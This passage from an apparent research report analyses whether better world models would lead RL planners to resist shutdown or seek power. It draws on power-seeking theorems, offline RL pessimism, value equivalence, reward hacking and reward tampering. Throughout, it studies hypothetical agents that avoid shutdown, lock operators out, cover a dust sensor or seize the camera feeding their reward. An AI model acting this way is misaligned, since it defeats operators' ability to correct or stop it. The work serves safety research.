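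Search can fail badly even when the model and value function are both perfect. Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a chain of states with a reward at the far end. At each step one action moves the agent along the chain, and every other action traps it for good. If the planner tries m random sequences of n actions, with A actions to choose from at each step, its chance of finding one that keeps the reward within reach is

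1 − (1 − 1/Aⁿ)ᵐ

With 10 actions and 1,000 sequences, the chance is 63% for 3-step plans and about one in ten million for 10-step plans. The planner would have to try about 7 billion sequences to have an even chance at 10 steps.

A planner like this could have a perfect model of how to avoid being switched off and still fail to do it, if that required a long, exact series of actions. But this protection depends on the search being random. If a learned policy suggests the right action half the time, 1,000 tries have about a 62% chance of finding a 10-step plan at least once. The agent in this example could also skip the search and move to the neighbouring state with the highest value. Chang and colleagues point out that planners guided by a learned policy still struggle with long plans when that policy is poor.

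Partly for this reason, many planners look only about three steps ahead. Looking further also takes more computing. In the *HaM-World* experiments, planning 20 steps ahead took 3.2 to 4.6 times as much computing as planning over the usual distance. When Jiang and colleagues gave a planner an accurate simulator, searching all the way to the end of the task was computationally infeasible because episodes usually lasted hundreds of steps.

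An exact model doesn't make up for a short horizon. Take the earlier choice between a terminal state and a corridor of 50 states leading to 1,000 places to stay. Suppose that a planner has an exact model and searches perfectly, but adds up rewards only over the next H steps, without discounting them, and has no value function. With the same random rewards, it prefers the corridor this often:

| Steps the planner looks ahead | Chance that it prefers the corridor |
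|---|---|
| 50 or fewer | 50% |
| 60 | 58% |
| 100 | 75% |
| 1,000 | 97% |

If the planner looks up to 50 steps ahead, the thousand options at the end don't affect its choice. The model is already exact, so making it more accurate can't change that. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari identify features of the rewards and transitions that limit how much reward an agent with an accurate model loses by looking only a short way ahead. So a planner with a short horizon may lose very little reward on its usual tasks and still fail to see the benefits of staying on.

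### Errors in the value function

A value function lets a planner take distant rewards into account without searching that far. If the planner looks three steps ahead, its choice at the start of the corridor depends largely on the values it assigns to the terminal state and to the third state of the corridor. With an accurate value function, the third state's value would reflect the thousand options at the end, even though the search doesn't reach them.

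But small errors in these estimates can matter a great deal. With an exact model and γ = 0.99, Sikchi and colleagues' formula multiplies search and value errors by these amounts:

| Steps the planner looks ahead | Multiplier for search error | Multiplier for value error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 198 |
| 3 | 34 | 65 |
| 10 | 10 | 19 |
| 100 | 1.6 | 1.2 |

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, total reward can't exceed 100. An error of 1 in the value function could then reduce a three-step planner's total reward by up to 65. That is the worst case, and typical losses may be far smaller. Longer plans depend less on the value function, but they are harder to search and, with a learned model, accumulate more prediction error.

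Chang and colleagues found that errors in an agent's value estimates can determine whether search helps. They compared two agents with similar designs, MR.Q and TD-MPC2, on 17 simulated control tasks. TD-MPC2 normally searches before acting, while MR.Q acts directly from a learned policy. Adding search made MR.Q worse on 16 of the 17 tasks. The same search procedure improved TD-MPC2 on 12, even though MR.Q's world model had the lower prediction error on 13.

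The main problem seems to be a mismatch in training. Search chooses the actions the agent takes and learns from, but the value function learns to predict what would happen if the learned policy chose the later actions. So it has to estimate the value of actions that are rare in its data, and it tends to overestimate them. The planner then looks for plans that lead to overrated states. *Scaling World-Model Reinforcement Learning Through Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the same danger and recommends keeping the search close to the policy that produced the data. A perfect world model would end model exploitation, but a planner could still exploit errors in its value function.

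Chang and colleagues' solution was to train ten value functions and always use the lowest of their estimates. They combined this with a few smaller changes in an agent called MRS.Q and tested it on over 50 tasks in four groups. Higher scores are better, but the scale for Gym differs from the others:

| Agent | Gym | DeepMind Control Suite | HumanoidBench, no hands | HumanoidBench, with hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
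| MR.Q, no search | 1.46 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| MR.Q with search | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| MRS.Q | 1.54 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

MRS.Q's score fell by 0.63 on Gym and 0.40 on HumanoidBench with hands when it used two value functions instead of ten, so the extra value functions account for much of the improvement. On the DeepMind Control Suite, MRS.Q still scored slightly lower than MR.Q did without search.

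These tasks didn't include a choice about shutdown, but errors in the value function could affect such a choice in either direction. If the value function underestimates the reward the agent could earn by staying on, a planner with an exact world model may accept shutdown when an optimal policy would avoid it. If it overestimates that reward, the planner may avoid shutdown even when accepting it would earn more. Using the lowest of ten estimates makes overestimation less likely, but it could make underestimation more likely.

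## Would a better model also be accurate about shutdown, oversight and resources?

A perfect model would predict the effects of resisting shutdown as accurately as anything else. A learned model improves mainly on situations like those in its training data, which may not include examples of an agent resisting its operators.

### What the training data covers

Coverage is how much of the space of states and actions the training data includes. Suppose a warehouse robot records a million transitions, and in ten of them an operator presses the stop button and the robot stops. A model could be completely wrong about all ten, and this would add only 0.00001 to its average error, although the worst-case error δ would be 1. The recordings contain no cases of a robot that keeps moving after the button is pressed, locks the operator out or takes a second battery. The model still makes predictions about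 these actions, but we can't check them against the training data.

More recordings of the same kind don't fill such gaps. Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, studied planners that learn from a fixed set of recordings and avoid actions whose results the model may get wrong. Even with unlimited recordings, the planner can fall short of the optimal policy by up to

2R / (1 − γ) × E[ γᵀ ]

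Rewards lie between −R and R, and T is the number of steps before the optimal policy first does something for which nobody can guarantee the model's accuracy. If R is 1 and γ is 0.99, the limit is 181 when T is 10 and 1.3 when T is 500. Kidambi and colleagues also prove that in some environments every method that learns only from the recordings loses nearly this much.

One experiment compared two datasets of equal size for each of four simulated robots. The first came from an untrained policy acting at random, and the second came from a partly trained policy. For a four-legged robot, the policy learned from the random data scored 1,001 points, and the one learned from the other dataset scored 3,663. For a two-legged robot called HalfCheetah, the scores were 2,698 and 6,028.

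Poor data coverage, usually a defect, could be a safeguard here. If the best policy for some objective involves resisting shutdown, a planner without data about resistance may choose a worse policy that allows shutdown.

### What a model could learn from other sources

A model can learn about shutdown from text and video as well as from its own agent's experience. Text on the internet explains how off switches, passwords, backups and budgets work, and includes many accounts of people evading supervision or hoarding money. Video shows people unplugging machines. A model trained on this data could contain a good deal of information about resisting shutdown even if no agent using it had ever tried.

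But these sources mostly describe what happens when people do such things, and some of them are fiction. To use them, the model would have to connect them to its own agent's actions and predict how its particular operators would respond.

Resisting shutdown may also consist of ordinary steps. A robot that often closes doors may have a model that correctly predicts that a closed door will keep an operator out. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, found that models can support behaviour missing from their data. They took recordings of HalfCheetah, a simulated robot, learning to run, changed the reward to also favour jumping, and trained a new policy using only those recordings. Under the new reward, the best recorded run scored 1,809 and the new policy averaged 4,017. The gain was smaller, from 2,312 to 2,531, when they used recordings of a simulated ant learning to run straight ahead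 to train a policy for running at an angle.

These recordings covered the robots' entire original training, so they included many kinds of clumsy movement as well as skilled running. Jumping is also much more similar to running than outwitting an operator is to moving boxes. The failures on Tian and colleagues' Cube task showed that predictions can still be wrong when the steps are familiar.

Broadly trained models therefore seem likely to learn the general facts about shutdown and resources well before they can predict whether a particular attempt to resist shutdown would succeed. A planner using such a model could correctly predict that staying on would be useful and still choose a method that fails.

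### Planning that avoids the unfamiliar

Pessimistic planning penalises or forbids actions for which the model's predictions are uncertain. MOPO and MOReL, early versions from 2020, both train a policy inside the world model, but a planner that searches before each action could use the same rules.

MOPO subtracts a penalty from the reward for each action:

adjusted reward = r(s, a) − λ × u(s, a)

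Here u is an upper limit on the model's error for that state and action, and λ scales the penalty. In the theory, λ is γ times the largest total reward available. If γ is 0.99 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, λ is 99. When u is 0.01, the penalty is then 0.99, almost as much as the largest reward the agent can receive in a step.

Yu and colleagues prove that the resulting policy π̂ satisfies, for every policy π,

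J(π̂) ≥ J(π) − 2λ × U(π)

where U(π) is the total discounted uncertainty along the paths that the model predicts for π. The model should be fairly accurate about the behaviour in the recordings, so U is small for that behaviour and π̂ should do about as well or better. If there is no uncertainty anywhere, π̂ is optimal.

In practice nobody knows the true error, so MOPO estimates it. It trains several copies of the model, each predicting a spread of possible next states, and uses the widest spread as u. Many similar methods instead measure how much the copies' predictions differ. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that these differences are meant to reflect a lack of data rather than randomness in the environment, which more data wouldn't remove.

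MOReL replaces MOPO's penalty with a cut-off. If any two of its four copies of the model disagree about an action by more than a set amount, MOReL treats the action as unknown. In the adjusted model, an unknown action leads to an extra state called HALT, where the agent stays forever and receives a very low reward at every step. A plan that includes an unknown action therefore gets no credit for anything that would have followed it, however valuable. Under MOPO's penalty, a large enough reward can justify a few risky steps.

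Pessimism reduced exploitation in Kidambi and colleagues' experiments. Without it, training in the model soon began to make the policy worse in the real environment on three of the four robots. Learning was steadier with pessimism, and the policy's score in the adjusted model never rose much above its real score.

The penalty can also make an agent perform worse than the data would allow. In one of Yu and colleagues' tests, half the recordings showed an expert policy for a hopping robot. Copying the recorded actions scored 111.9, MOPO scored 23.7, and MOPO without the penalty scored 56.0. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) reports that MOPO often fails to reach expert performance when the data include it.

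Newer methods keep the same two designs. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts MOPO's penalty for real robots, allowing cautious moves beyond the recorded behaviour. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends an imagined run when it reaches an unreliable prediction, which amounts to MOReL with a reward of zero in the final state. Zero deters the agent only if it could otherwise expect a positive total reward from continuing. On a task where every step gives a negative reward, the agent could favour ending the run early.

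### What happens when the uncertainty shrinks

While a model's predictions about resisting shutdown are uncertain, pessimism discourages the planner from trying it. This protection weakens as the model improves. Kidambi and colleagues expect larger datasets and better ways of representing states to let MOReL treat more actions as known, and MOPO is guaranteed to find optimal behaviour when the uncertainty is zero. Both methods restrict the planner because its model is unreliable, so they relax the restriction where the model becomes reliable.

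Take the earlier choice between accepting shutdown, worth 4, and avoiding it, worth 10. Suppose the model now predicts both values correctly but is unsure about avoiding shutdown. With λ set at 20, the planner's choice depends on that uncertainty:

| Total uncertainty about avoiding shutdown | Value after the penalty | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | Accept shutdown |
| 0.4 | 2 | Accept shutdown |
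| 0.2 | 6 | Avoid shutdown |
| 0 | 10 | Avoid shutdown |

The planner starts avoiding shutdown when the uncertainty falls below 0.3, even though its objective and the predicted values stay the same. Like the partly informed agent in Turner and colleagues' appendix, it behaves differently once it has more information. With a cut-off like MOReL's, the planner starts avoiding shutdown once every step of the plan counts as known.

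Pessimism can even favour resisting shutdown if shutdown is unfamiliar. Recordings often end when someone switches the robot off, so they may contain little about what happens next. If the planner's uncertainty about accepting shutdown were 0.3, the value of accepting it would be −2 after the penalty. The planner would then avoid shutdown whenever its uncertainty about avoiding it was below 0.6. Designers who rely on pessimism would therefore need to include many shutdowns in the training data or exempt shutdown from the penalty.

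The protection also depends on good estimates of uncertainty. If every copy of a model learns the same mistake, their predictions will agree and the penalty will be small. A planner that searches hard will tend to find these cases, because they combine a high predicted reward with a low penalty. Yu and colleagues warn that policies may behave unpredictably in new situations unless developers can reliably estimate uncertainty there.

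How fast the permitted region grows depends on where new data come from. A pessimistic planner avoids unknown actions, so it learns little about them from its own experience. Retraining on failures, broader datasets and deliberate tests of shutdown could provide more information. Tests that show how an agent might resist shutdown would help developers, but adding the results to the world model's training data would also reduce the uncertainty that discourages resistance.

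A designer could instead keep the agent close to recorded behaviour, however accurate its model becomes. Several older methods that don't use a world model restrict a policy to actions like those in its data. This restriction would continue to discourage resistance as long as the data contained none, but it can lower performance. On the jumping task, the best such method in Yu and colleagues' comparison scored 1,070 points, while MOPO scored 4,017. The difference was much smaller on the ant task, where the scores were 2,333 and 2,531.

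### Models that only need to predict value

So far, this report has called a model better if it predicts more of the environment correctly, but some planners use models with a narrower purpose. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that a model with limited capacity should learn only what the planner needs.

Planners often estimate a policy's value with repeated updates like those of value iteration. Each update replaces the estimate v for a state with

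expected reward now + γ × expected v of the next state

Two models are value equivalent for a given set of policies and functions v if they produce the same update for every policy and function in those sets. Suppose an action leads half the time to a state worth 10 and half the time to a state worth 0. A model that predicts the action will certainly lead to a third state, worth 5, is always wrong about where the agent ends up, but it gives the right update.

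The same model can fail badly under another objective. If the designer makes the first two states worth 10 each and the third worth nothing, the model predicts a value of 0 when the true value is 10. The argument about power assumes that developers can improve the world model and change the objective separately, but with a value-equivalent model, the objective helps determine what the model learns.

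Grimm and colleagues show that adding policies and functions narrows the range of acceptable models until only the true one is left. With 10 states and 2 actions, the transition probabilities are specified by 180 independent numbers. Requiring the right updates for two sufficiently different policies and five independent functions leaves at most 100 of them free, and requiring them for ten independent functions leaves none. A model for an agent with many different goals therefore has to be closer to the truth than a model for an agent with one goal.

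*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that value-equivalent models led to better policies than models trained to predict transitions on small navigation and control tasks, especially when the models had little capacity. It also proves that the best predictor of a given size may not be value equivalent, even when a value-equivalent model of that size exists. A follow-up, *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), notes that such models can ignore parts of the environment that are irrelevant to the task.

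Grimm and colleagues say that MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, can be understood in this way. Its training matches the model's predictions about values and policies to what it learns from play, using action sequences from its own policy as that policy improves. Grimm and colleagues suggest that MuZero outperformed similar systems partly because its training involved many policies and many functions.

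The model may have learned very little about plans outside that range. If every policy used in training accepts shutdown, value equivalence for those policies doesn't constrain the value the model predicts for blocking the off switch. That prediction could be too high or too low, and improving the model's accuracy for the original policies won't necessarily correct it.

If some training policies block the shutdown switch, a value-equivalent model has to learn how blocking it affects reward, but it doesn't have to represent the operators, the switch or the reasons for shutdown separately. The model could therefore be accurate enough for a planner to avoid shutdown, even if a person inspecting it would recognise little in it as oversight.

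### World models unlike ours

*Will power-seeking AGIs harm human society?* (2025), a paper co-authored by Maomei Wang, considers the possibility that the models of artificial general intelligences (AGIs), AI systems with abilities as broad as people's, divide up the world differently from ours. It contends that many arguments that AGIs would seek power rest on an unstated assumption that AGIs' models of how the world works would resemble ours. Without that assumption, it is unclear whether AGIs would seek the kinds of power that people usually worry about, or any familiar kind.

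The paper warns that AGIs with non-human world models might discover kinds of power that no existing list includes, and that people might not know to guard against them. It therefore proposes "world model alignment" as part of AI alignment, alongside the more familiar problem of giving AI systems the right values.

*Bounded Alignment* (2025) starts from a similar premise. It argues that AGI agents whose internal states are very different from ours will typically share no framework with us for agreeing about values, just as we share none with other animals.

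An AI model can represent things differently from people and still give accurate answers. Image classifiers provide modest evidence that such differences can occur. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, an essay by Joe Carlsmith, observes that small changes to a picture can fool these systems when they wouldn't fool a person, but adds that the systems may still be reliable enough for practical use.

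The argument from non-human models is limited because the power-seeking theorems depend on which states an agent can reach from which others, not on how the agent represents them. If cutting the power stops an agent from earning rewards, any model that accurately predicts those rewards has to reflect this, even if it contains nothing like our idea of shutdown. The argument is more persuasive about money, reputation and political influence, which work through other people's beliefs and institutions, because an agent has no reason to seek them if its model leaves them out.

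How much an agent's model can leave out depends on the agent's work. An agent that runs a company has to predict what money buys and what happens when someone withdraws the agent's permissions, so its model can't differ much from ours on those points. The model of an agent that only stacks boxes could differ far more.

In an essay, Carlsmith approaches the same question by asking what it would take for an AI to "go rogue", meaning to seek power in harmful ways that its designers didn't intend. He lists four conditions on the AI's agency. It must be able to search for plans and choose among them, its behaviour must result from that search, and it must be consistent enough to carry out the plan it chooses. The search must also include a plan for going rogue, which requires strategic awareness of how to gain power and what that power could achieve.

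The last condition doesn't require the agent's model to resemble ours. An agent with very unusual concepts could meet it, as long as its model linked some available action to a gain in power and that gain to its goals. The two views differ mainly in their default expectations. Carlsmith thinks the necessary understanding will normally come with smarter-than-human planning, because developers want systems that can run companies or complete week-long coding projects. Wang's paper leaves open whether such systems would recognise the kinds of power we know. Carlsmith's expectation seems more plausible for agents that do human jobs using human institutions.

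Even so, an accurate model isn't enough to meet the fourth condition. Carlsmith notes that a search can miss rogue plans, including some the AI would have chosen if it had considered them. A planner that only examines variations on ordinary warehouse routes might never consider locking the operator out, even if its model would have predicted the result correctly. Carlsmith also thinks that AI systems without this kind of awareness could do a lot of useful intellectual work, so developers may not always need to build it into planners.

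## Does the tendency of most reward functions apply to the objectives designers choose?

The power-seeking theorems are about most reward functions, with every rearrangement of the rewards counted equally. Designers choose one objective, usually after thinking about what the agent should do. We therefore need a further argument to conclude anything about that objective from the theorems.

### Counting objectives and choosing one

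Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, illustrates the problem with someone who could help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. If we rearrange the true moral values of these four actions in every possible way, one of the three bad actions ranks best in three quarters of the arrangements. That gives us no reason to expect a reasonably decent person to harm her.

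Thorstad considers two readings of the claim that most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown. The first is about a single agent, and it can't be used to predict what that agent will do, because the agent acts on the reward function it has and not on rearrangements of it. The second is about design, and it relies on the assumption that designers could easily end up with one of the rearranged functions, which may be true but isn't shown by the theorems.

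An objective's rarity alone does little to stop a designer from choosing it deliberately. If one objective in 1,000 favours accepting shutdown, about ten well-informed yes-or-no decisions are enough to single it out, and about 20 are enough if it is one in a million. Knowing which objectives favour accepting shutdown is harder. If their conditions hold, the theorems show that an objective chosen without any thought for shutdown will probably favour avoiding it. Thorstad grants something close to this, saying that the theorems show at most that design requires some judgement.

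A 2015 model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares shows what such judgement would have to achieve. Its universe consists of regions filled with bits. The agent values bits set to 1 and gives each region a weight. It gains energy by scrambling 1s and spends energy turning 0s into 1s, so it strips regions with low weights to fill those with high weights. If people live in a region with a low weight, they lose their resources. Thorstad replies that designers set the weights and could give the human region a high one. The agent would then bring resources into that region, but it would use them to set bits to 1, whether or not the people there wanted that. Designers would also have to make the agent value the right things within the region.

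Thorstad also gives an example in which the counting argument predicts harmless agents. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it, which would give designers an easy way to make agents harmless. Someone who objects that a sophisticated agent would value all the sheep-counting states alike is no longer treating every rearrangement of rewards equally, so they can't rely on the count to show that agents avoid an ordinary shutdown state.

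One could reply by counting only objectives that designers might plausibly use. In their Montezuma's Revenge example, Turner and Tadepalli varied the weights on four items rather than the reward for every state. Suppose a warehouse robot's reward similarly depends only on the parcels it delivers. It delivers none while counting sheep in Dreamland, so Dreamland is worth no more than shutdown. Any positive weight on a parcel it could deliver favours staying at work. This reply preserves the conclusion about shutdown, but it depends on an assumption about what designers reward, and Thorstad objects that the theorems leave such assumptions out.

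Staying at work is also very different from taking power over people. Most people could use more money, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they care about other things too. Thorstad argues that the theorems would have to show that agents want power enough to permanently disempower humanity to get it.

### When near-absolute power is within reach

Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* responds to this kind of criticism and drops the assumption that agents maximise a discounted sum of rewards. Its agents instead give each final outcome a utility between 0 and 1 and maximise expected utility. The paper assumes only that no outcome is more likely than another to be an agent's favourite and that the agent isn't indifferent between all of them.

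Power here is the range of probabilities an agent can give to outcomes. If one option offers everything another does and more, an agent with unknown goals is more likely than not to choose the broader option. If that option extends the agent's range in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will accept at least a small risk to get it.

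Many options can't be ranked this way, however. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 3/12, leaving each of the others at 1/12. Tarsney's formulas give these expected utilities:

| Agent's goals | Rule out one outcome | Boost one outcome |
|---|---|---|
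| Easy to please (nine outcomes worth 1, one worth 0) | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please (one outcome worth 1, nine worth 0) | 0.11 | 0.25 |

An agent that finds most outcomes acceptable will want protection from the worst one, while an agent that finds few acceptable will want a better chance of the best one. We therefore can't predict which option an unknown agent will choose just from knowing that power is useful.

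Tarsney thinks predictions of power-seeking are stronger for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome almost for certain. Such power is worth nearly 1 to any agent, where 1 is the value of its best outcome. If an attempt to gain it succeeds with probability p and failure is worth 0, the attempt is worth about p. An agent that expects 0.3 without trying will try if p is above roughly 0.3, but one that expects 0.95 will try only if success is nearly certain. In a world with many powerful agents, where seeking power is risky and closes off other options, we may not be able to predict much about what an agent will do from the general usefulness of power.

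A better world model could affect this choice in either direction. It could raise p by helping the planner find plans that work, but it would also help the planner recognize when p is low. A planner whose model puts p at 0.6 when the true figure is 0.1 may make an attempt that it would have rejected with an accurate model.

One objection to Tarsney is that we know something about goals that somebody designed. Tarsney concedes that the goals of real AI agents may be nothing like random ones, and that agents may predictably have values that keep them from seeking power. An agent might also be averse to power-seeking in itself. If we know nothing about the agent, this aversion is as likely as an attraction, but developers who train for the aversion would make it more likely. Still, Tarsney's case for concern doesn't need a confident prediction, because even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent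 agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

One agent's power in this sense needn't reduce anyone else's. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering pizza. They all like the same toppings and would each defer to any request, so each has absolute power over the order. Conflict becomes likely when agents want different things and won't defer.

### Goals that fit the training rewards

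Even if designers choose a reward function carefully, it may not determine which goal the agent learns. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, start with an agent that behaves optimally in training under the designers' reward function. They define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions under which the agent's actions in training would be optimal, and they assume that the agent has learned one of them.

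Training can be consistent with goals that nobody intended, as in the video game CoinRun. The coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" required the same actions. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. None of the states it can reach from there appeared in training. Rewards in those states had no effect on its training behaviour, so swapping them turns one goal compatible with that behaviour into another.

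The agent collects the shutdown state's reward only once, but it can return repeatedly to some other states. If a compatible goal favours shutdown, swapping the shutdown state's reward with a recurring state's reward makes carrying on better, as long as the agent's discounted visits to the recurring state add up to more than 1. If n states meet this condition, Turner and Tadepalli's main theorem implies that at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals avoid shutdown, or at least 90% if there are nine such states.

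How far ahead the agent looks determines which states count. If it can reach a state in k steps and then stay there, the condition is

γᵏ⁻¹ / (1 − γ) > 1

The state has to be within 22 steps if the effective horizon is 10 steps, but it can be up to 459 steps away if the horizon is 100. A longer horizon therefore strengthens the result even if the world model stays the same.

Krakovna and Kramar list their simplifying assumptions:

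- The agent learns a goal, which they treat as a reward function.
- Training picks that goal at random from the compatible set.
- The numbers of states and actions are finite.
- No reward is negative.
- The discount factor is high.
- The agent can't get from the new situation back to any state it saw in training.

The assumption that the goal is chosen at random is the hardest to accept. Learning algorithms favour some goals over others that fit the data equally well, which is a narrower form of Thorstad's objection. An agent that accepted shutdown in many varied training situations might well accept it in a new one. The rule against negative rewards also matters, because in many navigation tasks every step is penalised and shutting down ends the penalties. Shutdown also starts at a disadvantage in the proof because it gives its reward only once, whereas the terminal states in the earlier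 corridor example give reward forever.

The result does show that good behaviour in training doesn't determine what an agent would do in unfamiliar situations. A planner with a handwritten objective avoids this particular problem, but one with a learned objective doesn't, because many reward models can fit the same human judgements and still give different rewards in situations the judges never saw. A planner that searches widely is likely to reach some of those situations.

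### Is reward what a trained agent pursues?

Alexander Turner, who led the work on both sets of theorems, later called the optimal-policy setting a "red herring for alignment". Turner considers the later theorems about retargetability more relevant to real agents and thinks the earlier ones encouraged the mistaken assumption that training an agent with reward produces an agent that wants reward.

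Turner argues that reward changes an agent during training by making whatever led to the reward more likely to happen again. A robot rewarded whenever it puts rubbish in a bin may come to care about rubbish and bins without caring about reward. It might refuse to press its own reward button, since doing so would train it to press buttons instead of tidying up. Turner has since acknowledged that agents built on language models may be more likely to learn to think about reward, since these models have already been trained on text about it.

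This objection mainly applies to policies that training shapes directly. It is much weaker for planners like those Agrawal and colleagues tested, which compare predicted outcomes with a goal every time they act. Such a planner pursues its objective because its designers built it to. Turner accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans to maximise reward, would pursue reward, and suspects that whether other systems would too depends on how much of their computation is search when they act.

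An agent can use a world model without being a planner in this sense. Dreamer 4 learned its policy inside a world model, but the result is still a trained policy, so Turner's objection applies to it. Planners that search a few steps ahead and rely on a learned value function fall between trained policies and pure planners, since training determines how they judge everything beyond those steps.

Thorstad raises a related objection, the "wise fool problem". The theorems are about agents clever enough to overpower humanity, but they model these agents with simple forms of reinforcement learning, which can't capture how a sophisticated agent would weigh reasons for and against shutdown. The objection is fair for a person, or for an AI system that reasons as people do. But a planner can be a wise fool, because developers can improve its world model for years and still leave it with an objective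 as crude as matching a picture.

Thorstad also points out that existing AI systems can reproduce a wide range of human moral judgements, so we can't assume that more advanced ones would fail to understand why disempowering people is wrong. A good world model might well predict that people would condemn a plan, but the planner would reject the plan for that reason only if its objective took their condemnation into account.

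### An accurate model serves whatever objective it is given

In the earlier example with three plans, accepting shutdown was worth 4, avoiding it was worth 10, and a phantom shortcut was worth nothing. The planner avoided shutdown once its model was accurate enough. Now suppose the designers value accepting shutdown at 12, and the model, with error e, overrates the shortcut at 20e:

| Model error e | Accept shutdown | Avoid shutdown | Phantom shortcut | Planner's choice |
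|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 12 | 1 | 18 | Phantom shortcut |
| 0.7 | 12 | 3 | 14 | Phantom shortcut |
| 0.3 | 12 | 7 | 6 | Accept shutdown |
| 0 | 12 | 10 | 0 | Accept shutdown |

With this objective, improving the model makes the planner accept shutdown. The planner and the model improvement are the same as before, and only the value of accepting shutdown has changed.

The right value for being switched off is hard to find. If finishing the task undisturbed is worth 10 and being switched off is worth 12, the planner does better by provoking its operators into switching it off, and an accurate model would help it find a way. Lowering the value to exactly 10 removes that incentive, but then even a tiny error can make the planner prefer one outcome to the other.

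The objective could also depend on human judgement. Thorstad suggests having the agent estimate the probability that people would judge an act not to be morally catastrophic, and multiplying the act's value by that probability. If the estimate is 0.3 for avoiding shutdown and 1 for accepting it, the value of avoiding shutdown falls from 10 to 3 while the value of accepting it stays at 4, so the planner accepts. Thorstad says a convincing argument about power would have to rule out this and several other simple fixes. But the estimate also comes from a learned model, so a planner that searches through many plans may find one that the model wrongly rates as acceptable.

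### Errors in the reward function

In *Defining and characterizing reward gaming*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when optimising a proxy, an imperfect stand-in for the true reward function, could make behaviour worse. They warn that a learned proxy might overlook side effects or encourage power-seeking. They formally define a proxy and a true reward function as hackable if the pair produces a value inversion. Here the error is in the reward rather than the transitions.

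Skalse and colleagues proved that these inversions are almost unavoidable under the same conditions as inversions caused by a world model. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* later gave a single proof of both results.

The two problems differ when the planner chooses from a finite list of policies. Suppose three policies are truly worth 0, 5 and 10, and a proxy rates them 0, 10 and 10. The proxy gives the better two the same rating, but it never rates a worse policy above a better one. Skalse and colleagues proved that a useful proxy of this kind exists for any finite list. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* found that their proof needs one more condition, which excludes some degenerate lists, and showed that world models have no equivalent guarantee. But a designer would still have to find a safe proxy without knowing the true reward function exactly.

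*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also proves that every case of model exploitation can be recast as a case of reward hacking. Suppose a robot can be in a safe area, which earns 1 per step, or a trap, which earns nothing. The table gives the discounted number of visits that two policies really make to each:

| Policy | Visits to safe area | Visits to trap | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 8 |
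| B | 3 | 7 | 3 |

The faulty world model wrongly ranks B above A. Subtracting A's visits from B's gives a faulty reward function that makes the same mistake, with a reward of −5 for the safe area and +5 for the trap. In the true environment, A scores −30 and B scores 20 under this reward function, so it ranks B above A without any error in the transitions. The same subtraction works for any pair of policies that a model ranks wrongly, because the difference in scores is always a sum of squares, here 25 + 25.

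The reverse doesn't hold, because some mistakes in a proxy reward can't be reproduced by errors in a world model. Suppose the true objective rewards an agent for choosing one action, and the proxy rewards it for choosing another. The proxy wrongly ranks "always take the second action" above "always take the first action". No world-model error could cause this, because the reward depends only on the action and not on where it leads.

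A perfect world model has no errors for a planner to exploit, but it doesn't fix errors in the reward function and can make them matter more. For example, a cleaning robot's reward might depend on a dust sensor. If its model doesn't predict that covering the sensor would lower the reading, the planner has to clean the floor to earn reward. With a more accurate model, the planner could find the easier plan of covering the sensor.

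### Agents that interfere with their own reward

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in 2022 that sufficiently advanced agents would interfere with how they receive reward. In an article for The Decoder summarising the argument, Cohen and Hutter imagine a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. An agent sees the number through a camera and chooses actions to maximise it.

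The agent has to learn what produces its reward. In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains that programmers can give an agent the rules of chess, but nobody has a program for the real world. In his example, a box displays a number, and a camera reads it to set the agent's reward. The reward has always matched both the number on the box and the number the camera saw. To find out which one matters, the agent could put a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward would match the paper, so from then on it would try to control what the camera sees.

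Whether the test is worth making depends partly on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose the box always shows 0.6 and the test costs the agent one full step's reward. If the camera is what matters, the agent can get 1 at every later step. The agent will then test if it gives that possibility at least the following probability:

| Effective horizon | Discounted gain if the camera matters | Probability needed |
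|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 0.4 | Never worth testing |
| 10 steps | 3.6 | 17% |
| 100 steps | 39.6 | 1.5% |

An agent that believes its reward follows the camera has the more accurate model, but the designers would prefer it to keep believing, falsely, that its reward follows the box. In this case the harm comes from correcting an error in the agent's model, so better training data would not prevent it.

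Cohen and Hutter assume that the agent has no strong built-in belief about which explanation is right, that it is rational enough to test both when it loses little by doing so, and that it can interfere with its own feedback. Designers could try to change each of these conditions. Turner's objection also applies, because a trained agent that doesn't care about reward has no reason to seize the camera.

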